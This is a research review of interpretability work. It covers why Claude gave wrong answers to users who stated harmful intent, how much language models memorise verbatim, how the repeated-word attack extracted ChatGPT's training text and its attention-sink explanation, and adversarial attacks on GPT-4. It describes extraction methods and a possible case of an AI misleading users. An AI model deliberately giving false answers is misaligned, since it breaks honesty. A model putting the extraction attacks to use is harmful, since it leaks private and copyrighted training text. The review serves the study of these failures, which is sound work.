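The remaining explanation was that refusal interfered with these heads. Normally, the feature for "a multiple-choice answer is needed" at the current position combines with "correct answer" features on the right option to raise that option's attention score. The stated intent activates a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect", which in ordinary conversations is active when Claude detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature combines with "harm detection" features on the options to lower their attention scores.

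In an invented example, the right option normally scores 3 and the wrong one 1. If the right option looks more harmful, refusal subtracts 4 from its score and 1 from the wrong option's. The scores are then −1 and 0, so the head attends mainly to the wrong option.

The interaction between refusal and harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Refusal had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features. Suppressing the refusal feature only in the input to some middle-layer heads restored accuracy as well as suppressing it everywhere, which is strong evidence that the feature acts through these heads.

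But the account is incomplete. Suppressing the "harm detection" feature on the right option should also have restored the right answers, but did not do so consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features and layers. They also found that parts of the activations not captured by their features interacted with refusal. They presented the work as preliminary.

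### Strategy or reflex

The internal evidence only partly supports the view that Claude was deliberately giving a dangerous user wrong answers, although its behaviour looks that way from the outside. The model usually represented the right answer, and a feature related to harm and refusal caused many of the false ones. But the researchers did not find a representation of what the user would come to believe, or any step in which such a belief led the model to choose the wrong option. The features they found respond to harmful phrases and to situations that call for refusal.

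Claude's accuracy of 48.1% was close to chance, which also fits interference better than consistent deception. With two options, a model that could identify the right answer could score close to zero by always choosing the other one. This argument is not decisive, because an average near 50% could combine questions on which the model reliably misleads with others that it reliably answers correctly.

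A reflex could also serve to mislead people, even if the model does no planning when it answers. The base model still got every question right when the prompt stated a harmful intent. Later training must therefore have created or activated the behaviour, but nobody knows whether it rewarded wrong answers to harmful users or only refusals, which then spread to a format with no option to refuse. Goel and colleagues found signs of related interactions when Claude sent users who described medical symptoms to a doctor, and when it offered a legitimate invoice template to users who asked for a fake invoice. Claude redirected these users without giving them false answers, which makes a general refusal mechanism more plausible than one specialised in deception.

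A further experiment could help separate the two explanations by having the harmful user announce that they will do the opposite of whatever Claude recommends. A model trying to keep the user from the right option would then have to recommend it, while a refusal reflex should interfere as before. If the answers changed, researchers could look for features that represent the user's expected choice and suppress them. The auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 faced a similar question about the rigged tool and concluded that the model had not planned to deceive.

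## Verbatim memorisation of training text

By the end of 2023 researchers could measure in detail how language models copied passages word for word from their training text, but they could not explain why a model had stored one passage and not another, where in the network it kept the passage, or what caused it to output the passage. These gaps remained even though copying looks easier to explain than a false statement, since the source of a copied passage is somewhere in the training text.

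### Two definitions

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. Let $X$ be the training set and $\text{Gen}(p)$ the text a model generates from prompt $p$.

- Discoverable memorisation: $X$ contains a prefix $p$ followed directly by a passage $x$, and $\text{Gen}(p) = x$.
- Extractable memorisation: $X$ contains $x$, and someone without access to $X$ can construct a prompt $p$ such that $\text{Gen}(p) = x$.

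Measuring the first kind requires the training data, because the tester has to supply the true prefix. The second kind covers text that an outsider could obtain from the model.

Before November 2023, the two definitions had produced estimates that differed by a factor of about 100,000. Researchers who gave models about 50 tokens of a training document found that many models had memorised roughly 1% of their training data. But a 2021 extraction study led by Carlini had recovered only about 600 passages from GPT-2, or 0.00001% of its training data.

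One possible reason was that true prefixes bring out far more text than any prompt an outsider could think of. Another was that extraction was already producing a lot of training text that nobody recognised, since Carlini's team had to look up the outputs by hand on Google. Nasr and colleagues found that the second reason was mostly correct.

### Counting the copies

They repeated the 2021 method on nine open models whose makers had released the training data. They prompted each model with short random snippets of public text, generated a billion tokens, and searched the training data for every stretch of the output. To make the search fast, they used a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in a text, which a computer can search much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

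A copy counted only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. To choose this threshold, the researchers looked at news articles written after the training data was collected. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

When a model's training data was undisclosed, researchers searched for its output in nine terabytes of text from four large public collections. A 50-token match is strong evidence of copying, but the absence of a match proves little, so the results are lower bounds on memorisation.

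| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of output tokens in copied sequences | Different 50-token sequences copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| GPT-J | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| LLaMA | 7 | 0.294% | 627,719 |
| LLaMA | 65 | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| Falcon | 7 | 0.069% | 101,585 |
| OPT | 6.7 | 0.094% | 108,787 |

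The percentages are shares of the models' output, not of their training data. A model that repeated one software licence a thousand times would have a high percentage while revealing almost none of its training data, so the last column counts distinct sequences. Mistral copied over seven times as much as Falcon, a model of the same size. Gaps in the comparison text probably don't explain the difference, because that text included part of Falcon's training data.

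The number of copied sequences found also depends on how much text the researchers generate. In the first billion tokens, a small Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters produced more different copied sequences than GPT-J, but it ran out of new ones sooner. When Nasr and colleagues generated 500 times as much text from GPT-J, they collected over 30 million different copied sequences.

Nasr and colleagues also compared the two definitions directly on GPT-J, using a set of sequences that earlier researchers had tested with true prefixes. GPT-J had completed 5,010 of them correctly, and it also produced 1,799 of these (36%) when prompted with random snippets. The random snippets also drew out another 618 sequences from the set that GPT-J had not completed correctly from their true prefixes. Discoverable memorisation is therefore a reasonable guide to what outsiders can extract, but not a strict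 upper limit. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests missed some sequences because they made the model always choose its most likely next token.

### What chat training hid

ChatGPT seemed to be an exception. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model they tested as ChatGPT, to continue random snippets, only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to copied sequences, compared with 0.85% for a related model trained to follow instructions but not to chat.

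They then used a failure in which a repeated word made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant. For about $200, they recovered over 10,000 different passages of training text, the longest more than 4,000 characters. About 17% of the outputs they checked for personal information contained some that the model had memorised. Their automatic search of the nine terabytes probably undercounted the copies. In a sample of 494 outputs, it identified 70 as copies, while a manual web search identified 150.

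The most informative test used the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced. The researchers gave the beginning of each passage to ChatGPT and its sibling model and checked whether they continued it correctly for 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages and the sibling model 75%. ChatGPT had already produced all of these passages, so its low score cannot mean that it had lost them. Chat training had changed when the model recited its training text, but had removed little or none of that text. A developer who relied on the standard test with true prefixes would have concluded that ChatGPT memorised very little.

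### Deployed models since 2023

This was still true of commercial models two years later. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them on whole books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They measured how much of a book each model reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the models' highest shares were 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1.

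These are extreme cases. The researchers mainly chose books that an open Llama model was already known to have memorised, and most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the experimental settings differed. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect its safeguards more than how much it had memorised. Newer models from the same companies may behave differently.

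*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) reports that further training can make models output memorised text that was previously hidden. After such training, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. The three models had also memorised the same books in the same places, with correlations of at least 0.90. Since different companies built them, this suggests that which passages a model memorises depends more on the training text than on the details of any one network.

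All these tests tried to make models recite training text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how much models copy when nobody is trying to make them. It tested three open models, the largest of which was OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, and checked all output against the full training data. The longest copied stretch averaged 13 to 18 tokens after ordinary sentences, compared with 25 to 32 after prefixes taken from the training data. At most 0.03% of the outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more.

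In three of the four combinations of model and training data, the models copied about as much text, or more, when given no prompt or one common word as they did when given true prefixes. Most of the text they copied without true prefixes was licences, code and templates that appear many times in the training data. In ordinary use, models therefore seem to recite boilerplate often and distinctive text rarely.

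### How much, but not which

Researchers in 2023 knew that several factors increase memorisation, including model size. The share of output copied from training data was nearly three times as high for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as for the 7-billion-parameter version. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in newer models, with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 memorising up to 50% less code than a larger model trained on identical data.

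Text is also easier to extract when it appears many times in the training data or when a model is trained on it more than once. Nasr and colleagues speculate that ChatGPT was so vulnerable to extraction because OpenAI had trained it repeatedly on the same data.

A model is also more likely to recite a passage when the prompt contains more of the original text. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, took Wikipedia passages that a small model recited perfectly and shortened the text before them until the model wrote something else.

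These factors predict average rates of memorisation much better than individual cases. A model may be unable to reproduce verbatim some passages that appear more than five times in its training data, yet able to reproduce others that appear five times or fewer. The factors also describe only the training data, the size of the model and the prompt, not how the network stores a passage.

### How much a model can store

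Size presumably matters because parameters can hold only so much. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by treating memorisation as compression. The amount a model has memorised about some data $x$ is the number of bits needed to write $x$ down, minus the number still needed by someone who has the model:

$$\text{mem}(x) = H(x) - H(x \mid \theta), \qquad H(x \mid \theta) \approx -\log_2 p_\theta(x)$$

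Here $\theta$ is the trained model and $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability it gives to $x$. The researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries 11 bits ($2^{11} = 2{,}048$) and a string carries 704 bits. If training raises the probability of a string to $2^{-100}$, someone with the model needs only 100 more bits to specify the string, so the model has memorised the other 604.

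As the researchers added more strings, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter at twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

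$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 2.88 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} \approx 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}$$

That is one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. Ordinary text takes fewer bits to store than random strings because a model can already guess much of it. If recording the exact wording takes 3 extra bits per token, a 50-token passage takes 150 bits, and the model could store 192 million such passages. They would use all of the model's capacity and make up 0.064% of the training text.

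This conflicts less than it seems to with measurements of memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. But a licence that appears a thousand times counts as a thousand memorised sequences, even though the model has to store it only once. Many of the estimates also come from models trained on far less text per parameter.

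The figure of 3.6 bits is uncertain. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter when each invented biography appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits for models trained on random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the share in the example falls to 0.036%.

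*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier researchers trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. In its experiments, which made up to 40,000 passes over random facts, the number of facts a tiny model could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width, the number of dimensions in its residual stream. Width understates the size of these models, because each new entity in the data also needed its own embedding, and in the largest experiment the embeddings made up 99% of the parameters. When every parameter is counted, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all but the smallest datasets, which is close to the older estimate.

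Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text with all duplicates removed. As the amount of text grew, the models completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen. The completions that still matched the text were therefore good guesses rather than evidence of storage, but both definitions of memorisation count them as memorised text.

Exact matching can also miss memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found 76 sequences from *The Great Gatsby* that a Llama 2 model could reproduce with a few small differences but not exactly.

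### Why localisation failed

If a memorised passage were stored in one place, researchers could read it and perhaps erase it, but studies pointed to different parts of the model. Haviv and colleagues (2023) reported that early layers move the memorised token to the top of the model's predictions and later layers increase the model's confidence in it. Stoehr and colleagues (2024) identified one attention head in a lower layer of GPT-Neo 125M that attends to rare tokens and seems important for recitation. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), however, reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. The methods were also in doubt, as in the dispute over where models store facts.

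A language model recites memorised text using the same mechanisms it uses for ordinary writing. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) summarises work by Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), who found that certain tokens in the prompt act as triggers. In the lower layers, the representations of these tokens encode a few influential tokens of the passage to come, and the model fills in the rest using its general knowledge of language. If this is right, no single component stores the passage, and damaging the parts that help to recite it may also damage the model's ability to write.

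Dentan and colleagues suggest that the groups disagreed partly because they had mixed two kinds of text. Some passages can be guessed from their beginnings, for example because they repeat themselves or follow a template, while others have to be recalled. The researchers trained classifiers to sort passages using the attention patterns of Pythia models processing them. Of the 54 ways they tried of dividing up the passages, the division into guessed, recalled and not memorised fitted the patterns best. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed classifications, was 89.0% on its worst category. An existing scheme with four categories, based partly on how often a passage appears, scored 64.7%.

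Guessed passages were associated with attention in the lower layers, and recalled passages with attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers. This would explain both Stoehr's result and Menta's. However, the classifier's results are only correlations, and its inputs did not include the MLP layers, which might store much of the memorised text.

### Starting a passage and continuing it

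Lasy and colleagues asked a narrower question, better suited to circuit analysis, about which connections make a model begin to recite a passage and whether the same ones keep it reciting. They also used GPT-Neo 125M, and found 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it completed perfectly.

To study how recitation starts, the researchers shortened the text before each passage until the model was one token away from departing from the memorised text. In one example, the memorised sentence ends after "South Korean fencer", but the model, given the shortened text, predicted "who" as the next word. They paired this with a similar sentence about a sprinter, which the model had not memorised but did end with a full stop. To study how recitation continues, they added either the memorised token or the model's predicted token to the shortened text. They then used a fast approximation of activation patching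 to find the connections that mattered in each case.

The circuit for starting had 141 connections, or 0.43% of those in the model, and the smallest circuit for continuing had 14. The circuit for starting also worked for continuing. When the researchers corrupted it, the model chose the memorised continuation 12% of the time instead of 97%, as if they had corrupted the whole model. But the 14-connection circuit reproduced only 41% of the full model's effect on starting. Its small size only partly explains this, since a version with 141 connections still reached only 73%.

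Corrupting either circuit also stopped most recitation in other kinds of text, such as computer code. Making the model recite was much harder. On code, the circuit for continuing recitation raised the share of memorised tokens from about 10% to 13%, compared with the model's normal 78%. Lasy and colleagues propose that a small trigger decides when to recite, while the text is stored widely across the network. This could explain why recitation was easy to disrupt in their experiments, although Stoehr and colleagues had found memorised passages hard to corrupt.

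The evidence for a trigger is still thin. The circuits stopped working when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the matching sentence. The memorised token was sometimes just a full stop, so part of the circuit for starting recitation may only promote full stops in short biographies. GPT-Neo 125M is also very small, and larger models may start reciting in some other way.

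### How memorisation develops during training

In September 2026, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, took a different approach and asked how a passage gets into the parameters in the first place. They used the Pythia models, whose makers released the training data and many intermediate versions. For six sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they followed 128 sequences of 64 tokens, in four groups of 32:

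- repeated passages, which appear more than five times in the training data and which the final model recites
- rare passages, which appear at most five times and which the final model also recites
- two control groups with similar numbers of appearances, which the model does not recite

A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the other 32 exactly.

Each training step changes the parameters, and this raises or lowers the model's loss on a given passage. The researchers split that change into contributions from each training example in the step and from weight decay, a routine shrinking of the parameters. Each contribution is a product of three factors:

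$$\Delta \ell = -\underbrace{\lVert \Phi \rVert}_{\text{sensitivity}} \times \underbrace{\lVert u \rVert}_{\text{update size}} \times \underbrace{\cos(\Phi, u)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

Sensitivity is how much the loss on the passage changes when the parameters change. Update size is how far the contribution moves the parameters. Alignment is 1 if the move is in the best direction for learning the passage, 0 if it has no effect on the loss on the passage, and −1 if it is in the worst direction.

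Suppose a repeated passage has a sensitivity of 2. When it appears in training, it causes an update of size 0.1 with an alignment of 0.4, so its loss falls by 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08. Each step without the passage causes an update of size 0.5 with an alignment of −0.02, which raises the loss by 2 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02. Four such steps cancel the reduction, so the model retains the passage only if it keeps appearing in training. A rare passage might have an alignment of 0.25 with its own update and 0 with all others. Its loss falls by only 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.05, but the other updates don't reverse the reduction.

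The sizes in this example are invented, but Eichin and colleagues found the same pattern in the 1-billion-parameter model. Alignment with a passage's own update was about 0.3 to 0.4 for repeated passages, 0.25 for rare ones and 0.18 for the controls. The rest of the training data and weight decay both worked against the repeated passages from early on, but for rare passages the alignment with other data stayed near zero. This explains why repetition helps memorisation, at least in these models. It may also explain part of the effect of model size, because the forgetting was weaker in larger models.

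Both the learning and the forgetting were concentrated in the lower layers. Memorised passages differed most clearly from controls in the MLP layers, although the attention layers contributed too. The concentration in lower layers fits poorly with the idea that models use those layers mainly for guessed passages, because Eichin and colleagues had excluded repetitive text and code. A model may learn a passage in different layers from those it uses for attention while reciting it.

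Memorisation also began early. The model's loss on repeated passages separated from its loss on the controls after 256 training steps. For rare passages, this happened after about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers tested whether they could use this early separation to predict which of the 128 sequences the final model would recite. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that used only the model's loss on each sequence was right 84.4% of the time. Adding the decomposition raised its accuracy to 90.6%, and by step 40,000 to 96.1%. The decomposition helped more in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where it raised accuracy at step 10,000 from 77.3% to 88.3%.

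The improvement from 84.4% to 90.6% amounts to only eight of the 128 sequences. The classifier was also partly detecting memorisation that had already happened, since by step 10,000 the 1-billion-parameter model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages. But the approach does predict whether an individual passage will be memorised, which the general factors known in 2023 could not do well.

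In the final experiment, the researchers ranked the parameters by how much their changes had helped the model learn the memorised passages, then set the top ones to zero. Zeroing as few as two in every 100,000 parameters stopped the 1-billion-parameter model from reciting any of the passages, and raised the loss on the controls by less than 0.1. Most of these parameters were in attention layers. Learning had been most distinctive in the MLP layers, so the best place to block recitation is not necessarily where most of the learning happened.

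The researchers tested the removal on the same 64 passages they had used to choose the parameters. The result does not show that the same parameters matter for other memorised text, or that the model's other abilities survive. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, switching off a single attention head in the first layer also prevented most recitation, but it raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25. The same search found no such head in larger models.

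The study by Eichin and colleagues has other limits. Pythia's developers did not release everything needed to reconstruct the training steps, so the researchers simulated them and left out one component. They studied no model larger than 6.9 billion parameters. They also could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Such differences can change whether a passage meets the definition of memorisation, which requires 32 exact tokens.

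Researchers disagree about whether rare passages are a distinct category of memorised text. Dentan and colleagues found no distinct attention pattern for passages that appeared only a few times in the training data, and they doubt that models memorise text from so few examples. Many such passages may have near copies elsewhere in the data. Eichin and colleagues counted only exact copies, so near copies may have reinforced some of the passages they classed as rare. Training a model on new passages inserted a known number of times, with no near copies, would show whether a few exposures are enough for memorisation.

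## A failure of 2023 that was later explained

In July 2023, Nasr and colleagues discovered a failure in ChatGPT that they later used to extract its training text. When they asked the model to repeat the word "poem" forever, it wrote the word several hundred times and then drifted into unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small part was copied from the training data. In March 2025, another group traced the drift in open models to one or two neurons. Their account explains why a model stops repeating the word much better than why it then produces training text.

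### What the discoverers knew

ChatGPT drifted away from repeating a word only when the word was a single token. With words of two or more tokens, it either kept repeating the word or replied that this would not be productive. ChatGPT's probabilities were not available, so Nasr and colleagues measured the effect on its sibling model. After about 250 repeats of a single-token word, the probability of one more repeat fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats.

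The choice of word mattered too. Prompts with "company" produced training text over 164 times as often as prompts with "know", and prompts with "book" or "poem" produced paragraphs from novels and complete poems.

Nasr and colleagues could not explain the single-token rule, but they had an intuition about the drift. Developers usually join many documents into one long training example, with a special marker between them, and a model learns to ignore everything before the marker. A long run of one token might "reset" the model in the same way. They tested this on LLaMA 7B, which also drifts. As the repeats went on, the attention queries in its last layer became more and more like the query at the start-of-text marker, which did not happen with ordinary text. This correlation in the last layer did not show which components were responsible.

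### Attention sinks

The explanation depends on attention sinks, which *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) described that September. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token.

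An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the head still has to put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors, which carry the information a head moves, are unusually small, so attending to it changes very little. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker.

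They argue that sinks help by keeping the tokens' information from mixing too much. Changing a word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the vectors of other tokens much more when they had removed the start marker.

Xiao and colleagues showed how much a trained model can depend on its sinks. To save memory, they let Llama 2 13B attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens of a book. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 5,158. Perplexity fell to 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

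In many models the sink token also has a few enormous activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found some in Llama 2 7B that were about 10,000 times the median. Setting four of these to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual values did no harm, and neither did zeroing the same number of ordinary activations.

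Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how such values can attract attention. If a few huge entries dominate a token's vector, the rescaled vector that the next layer reads is nearly the same in every text, so later heads can learn to attend to it. They also found that changes to a model's design or training could suppress either the huge activations or the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. Transformers in general therefore probably don't need sinks, although models that have learned to rely on them do.

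### How repetition imitates a first token

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out how Llama 2 7B creates its sink:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Its heads prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and its output contains no information from other tokens. Every later token receives a mixture.
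2. Two neurons in the next layer respond to this mark and add very large values to the token's vector. Later layers then attend to it heavily.

The first layer detects a token that has not mixed with any others, which is normally the first token. In a long run of identical tokens, each token mixes almost entirely with copies of itself. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, so the layer marks these tokens as well.

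Yona and colleagues support this with a theorem. Suppose a text has a fixed prefix of $k$ tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token. As $n$ grows, the model's final vector for the last copy approaches the one it would compute if that token were the whole text.

The proof starts with one layer. Let $v$ be the value vector of the repeated token, $v_j$ the value vector of prefix token $j$, $\alpha_j$ the attention it receives from the last copy, and $P$ the sum of these weights. The attention output at the last copy is

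$$(1 - P)\,v + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j v_j$$

A token on its own would give exactly $v$. If no value vector is longer than $r$, the two outputs differ by at most

$$2rP \le \frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $\delta$ depends on how widely the attention scores can vary. Nothing in the numerator grows with $n$, so the difference shrinks towards zero. Each later layer can magnify it only by a limited factor, so it disappears in the full network too.

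The table uses an invented example with a five-token prefix to show how quickly the prefix's share of attention falls.

| Repeats | All tokens weighted equally | Each prefix token weighted 50 times as heavily as a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 96% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 2.4% |

The last column is probably closer to Llama 2, whose first-layer heads attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. This may be why the failure appears only after hundreds of repeats.

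The instruction to repeat the word is part of the prefix, so its influence fades too. That cannot be the whole cause, because the instruction's influence should also fade when the word has two tokens, and those words did not make the models drift. But a mixture of two different tokens does not normally look like a token on its own, so the first layer should not mark it. This would explain why the word had to be a single token, which had puzzled Nasr and colleagues.

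### The evidence

Yona and colleagues measured the length of the repeated tokens' vectors at the layer with the sink neurons. The length grew with the number of repeats until it was close to that of the start marker's vector, far above the average for ordinary text. Setting the sink neurons to zero greatly shortened the vectors of both the start marker and the repeated tokens, so the same neurons were responsible for the length of both.

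They found similar neurons in three other models.

| Model | Repeats needed to create a sink | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |

Yona and colleagues also used the explanation to design a correction. It records a sink neuron's activation at the second token, where it is normally low, and gives every later token the same value, leaving the first token's sink intact. On five standard benchmarks, the scores of LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and Mistral all changed by less than two points. They call the changes negligible, although Mistral's score fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. They give examples to show that the correction prevents the drift, but no success rate.

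An independent test followed in September 2026. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, forced the sixteenth token of ordinary texts to attend only to itself. They counted the heads that gave this token more than 30% of their attention on average. In two Llama models, Qwen2 7B and Pythia 1B, the share of such heads rose from below 1% to between 47% and 84%. In a newer Mistral model it rose only from 4% to 15%. Changing the position code in the first token's key had little effect, so that code probably does not create the sink.

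Kiya and colleagues also gave the models 64 copies of one token without a start marker. In Llama 3.2 3B, every copy developed huge activations. When they put a different token near the beginning, only the copies before it did, as expected if mixing is what matters. The pattern was consistent in three of the five models, but weaker and more dependent on the choice of words in Mistral and Pythia.

This explanation does best on the test of intervention, because researchers could both remove the enlarged vectors and create them at a chosen position. It does fairly well on prediction, because the expected effects appeared in models that Yona and colleagues had not analysed. It is weaker on coverage. Even in Llama 2, repeating some tokens, such as "dust", creates no sink, and nobody has explained why. Yona and colleagues also found that all four models had sink neurons, but that the first layer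 worked in this way only in Llama 2.

GPT-2 creates its sink differently. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, whereas the theorem covers only models whose position codes act on queries and keys. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that replacing the first position's vector with the second's cut average attention to the first token from 56% to 2%, while removing the token's own embedding left it at 56%. A word repeated later in the text does not have the first position's vector, so GPT-2 should be less likely to treat it as a first token.

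### Why training text comes out

The theorem suggests a partial answer. If the model processes the last "poem" in a long run as it would a text consisting only of "poem", it should continue as if a new document had begun with that word. This fits the finding that prompts repeating "poem" and "book" produced literature. It also fits how base models behave with almost no prompt. When Barmina and colleagues gave three base models only a start-of-document marker, between 1.9% and 41.4% of the outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text (mostly boilerplate), depending on the model and the training data. The link to repeated words is an inference, because they did not test them.

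But a model can drift without reciting any memorised text, as LLaMA 7B did in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) found that when its models drifted after many repeated tokens, only about 0.2% of the text they produced was memorised. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) reports that recitation in Llama 2 70B followed a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty about the next token, which other kinds of drift usually lacked. An attention sink alone does not explain why only some drift leads to recitation.

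Yona and colleagues accept that the route from sinks to training text "remains unclear". Their main example of a possible leak, a passage about 3D printing that Pythia 12B produced, paraphrases a web page in the training data instead of copying it. A more direct test would compare what a model with public training data recites after a thousand repeats of a word with what it recites when the word appears once, as the whole prompt. If the false first token is the main cause, the model should recite similar passages, in similar amounts, in both cases.

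### Whether this is what happened in ChatGPT

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether ChatGPT failed in the same way, because they don't have its weights. The single-token rule is the best evidence that it did, since the mechanism explains the rule and a general loss of the instruction does not. ChatGPT's sudden change after about 250 repeats also fits, although the open models needed between 450 and 4,000.

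GPT-2 has an attention sink but creates it with other components, so even knowing that ChatGPT had a sink would not show that repetition could imitate the first token. Nasr and colleagues also found that their text-extraction method did not work on any other production model they tried. OpenAI could settle much of the question by measuring whether the vectors of repeated tokens suddenly lengthen shortly before the model drifts.

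### What made this case tractable

Several conditions helped researchers explain this failure within about 16 months of its publication:

- Open models with the same failure were available, so researchers could read their activations and switch off neurons.
- The trigger was narrow. They could repeat one token, vary the number of repeats and see when the behaviour changed.
- The failure had an internal sign that was easy to measure, because the vectors of the repeated tokens became many times longer than usual.
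- Only one or two neurons per model produced that sign, so a simple intervention could test the explanation.

Earlier work on attention sinks also helped, because it had connected heavy attention to the first token with unusually large activations. False statements are harder to explain, because many different prompts can produce them and no single activation is thousands of times larger than the others.

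## Adversarial fragility

Unlike the repeated-word failure, most failures under hostile inputs have no narrow trigger or obvious internal sign. Someone can reword a film review so that a model misjudges it, or disguise a dangerous request so that the model answers instead of refusing. By the end of 2023 researchers could reliably cause both kinds of failure. They disagreed about why rewording causes misjudgements, and had only begun to look inside language models for the reason disguised requests succeed.

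### GPT-4 on altered texts

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first test used AdvGLUE, a public benchmark of texts that other researchers had altered to mislead language models on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. GPT-4 was right 78.2% of the time, GPT-3.5 67.4%, and the best earlier model on the benchmark's leaderboard 65.8%. GPT-4's accuracy was 9 percentage points lower than on unaltered texts, while the earlier model's was 27 points lower.

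The researchers then built new altered texts by attacking three much smaller open models, and gave these texts to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

| Test texts | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 78.2% | 67.4% |
| Built against Alpaca 7B | 55.6% | 49.2% |
| Built against Vicuna 13B | 59.0% | 50.4% |
| Built against StableVicuna 13B | 63.3% | 59.7% |

GPT-4 was still the more robust of the two, but attacks developed without access to it often worked. One method of altering texts succeeded against GPT-4 89.2% of the time. When deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, GPT-4 was 92% accurate on AdvGLUE but 23% accurate on texts designed to attack Alpaca, which is far worse than guessing. A good score on the standard benchmark was therefore a poor guide to how well the model would withstand new attacks.

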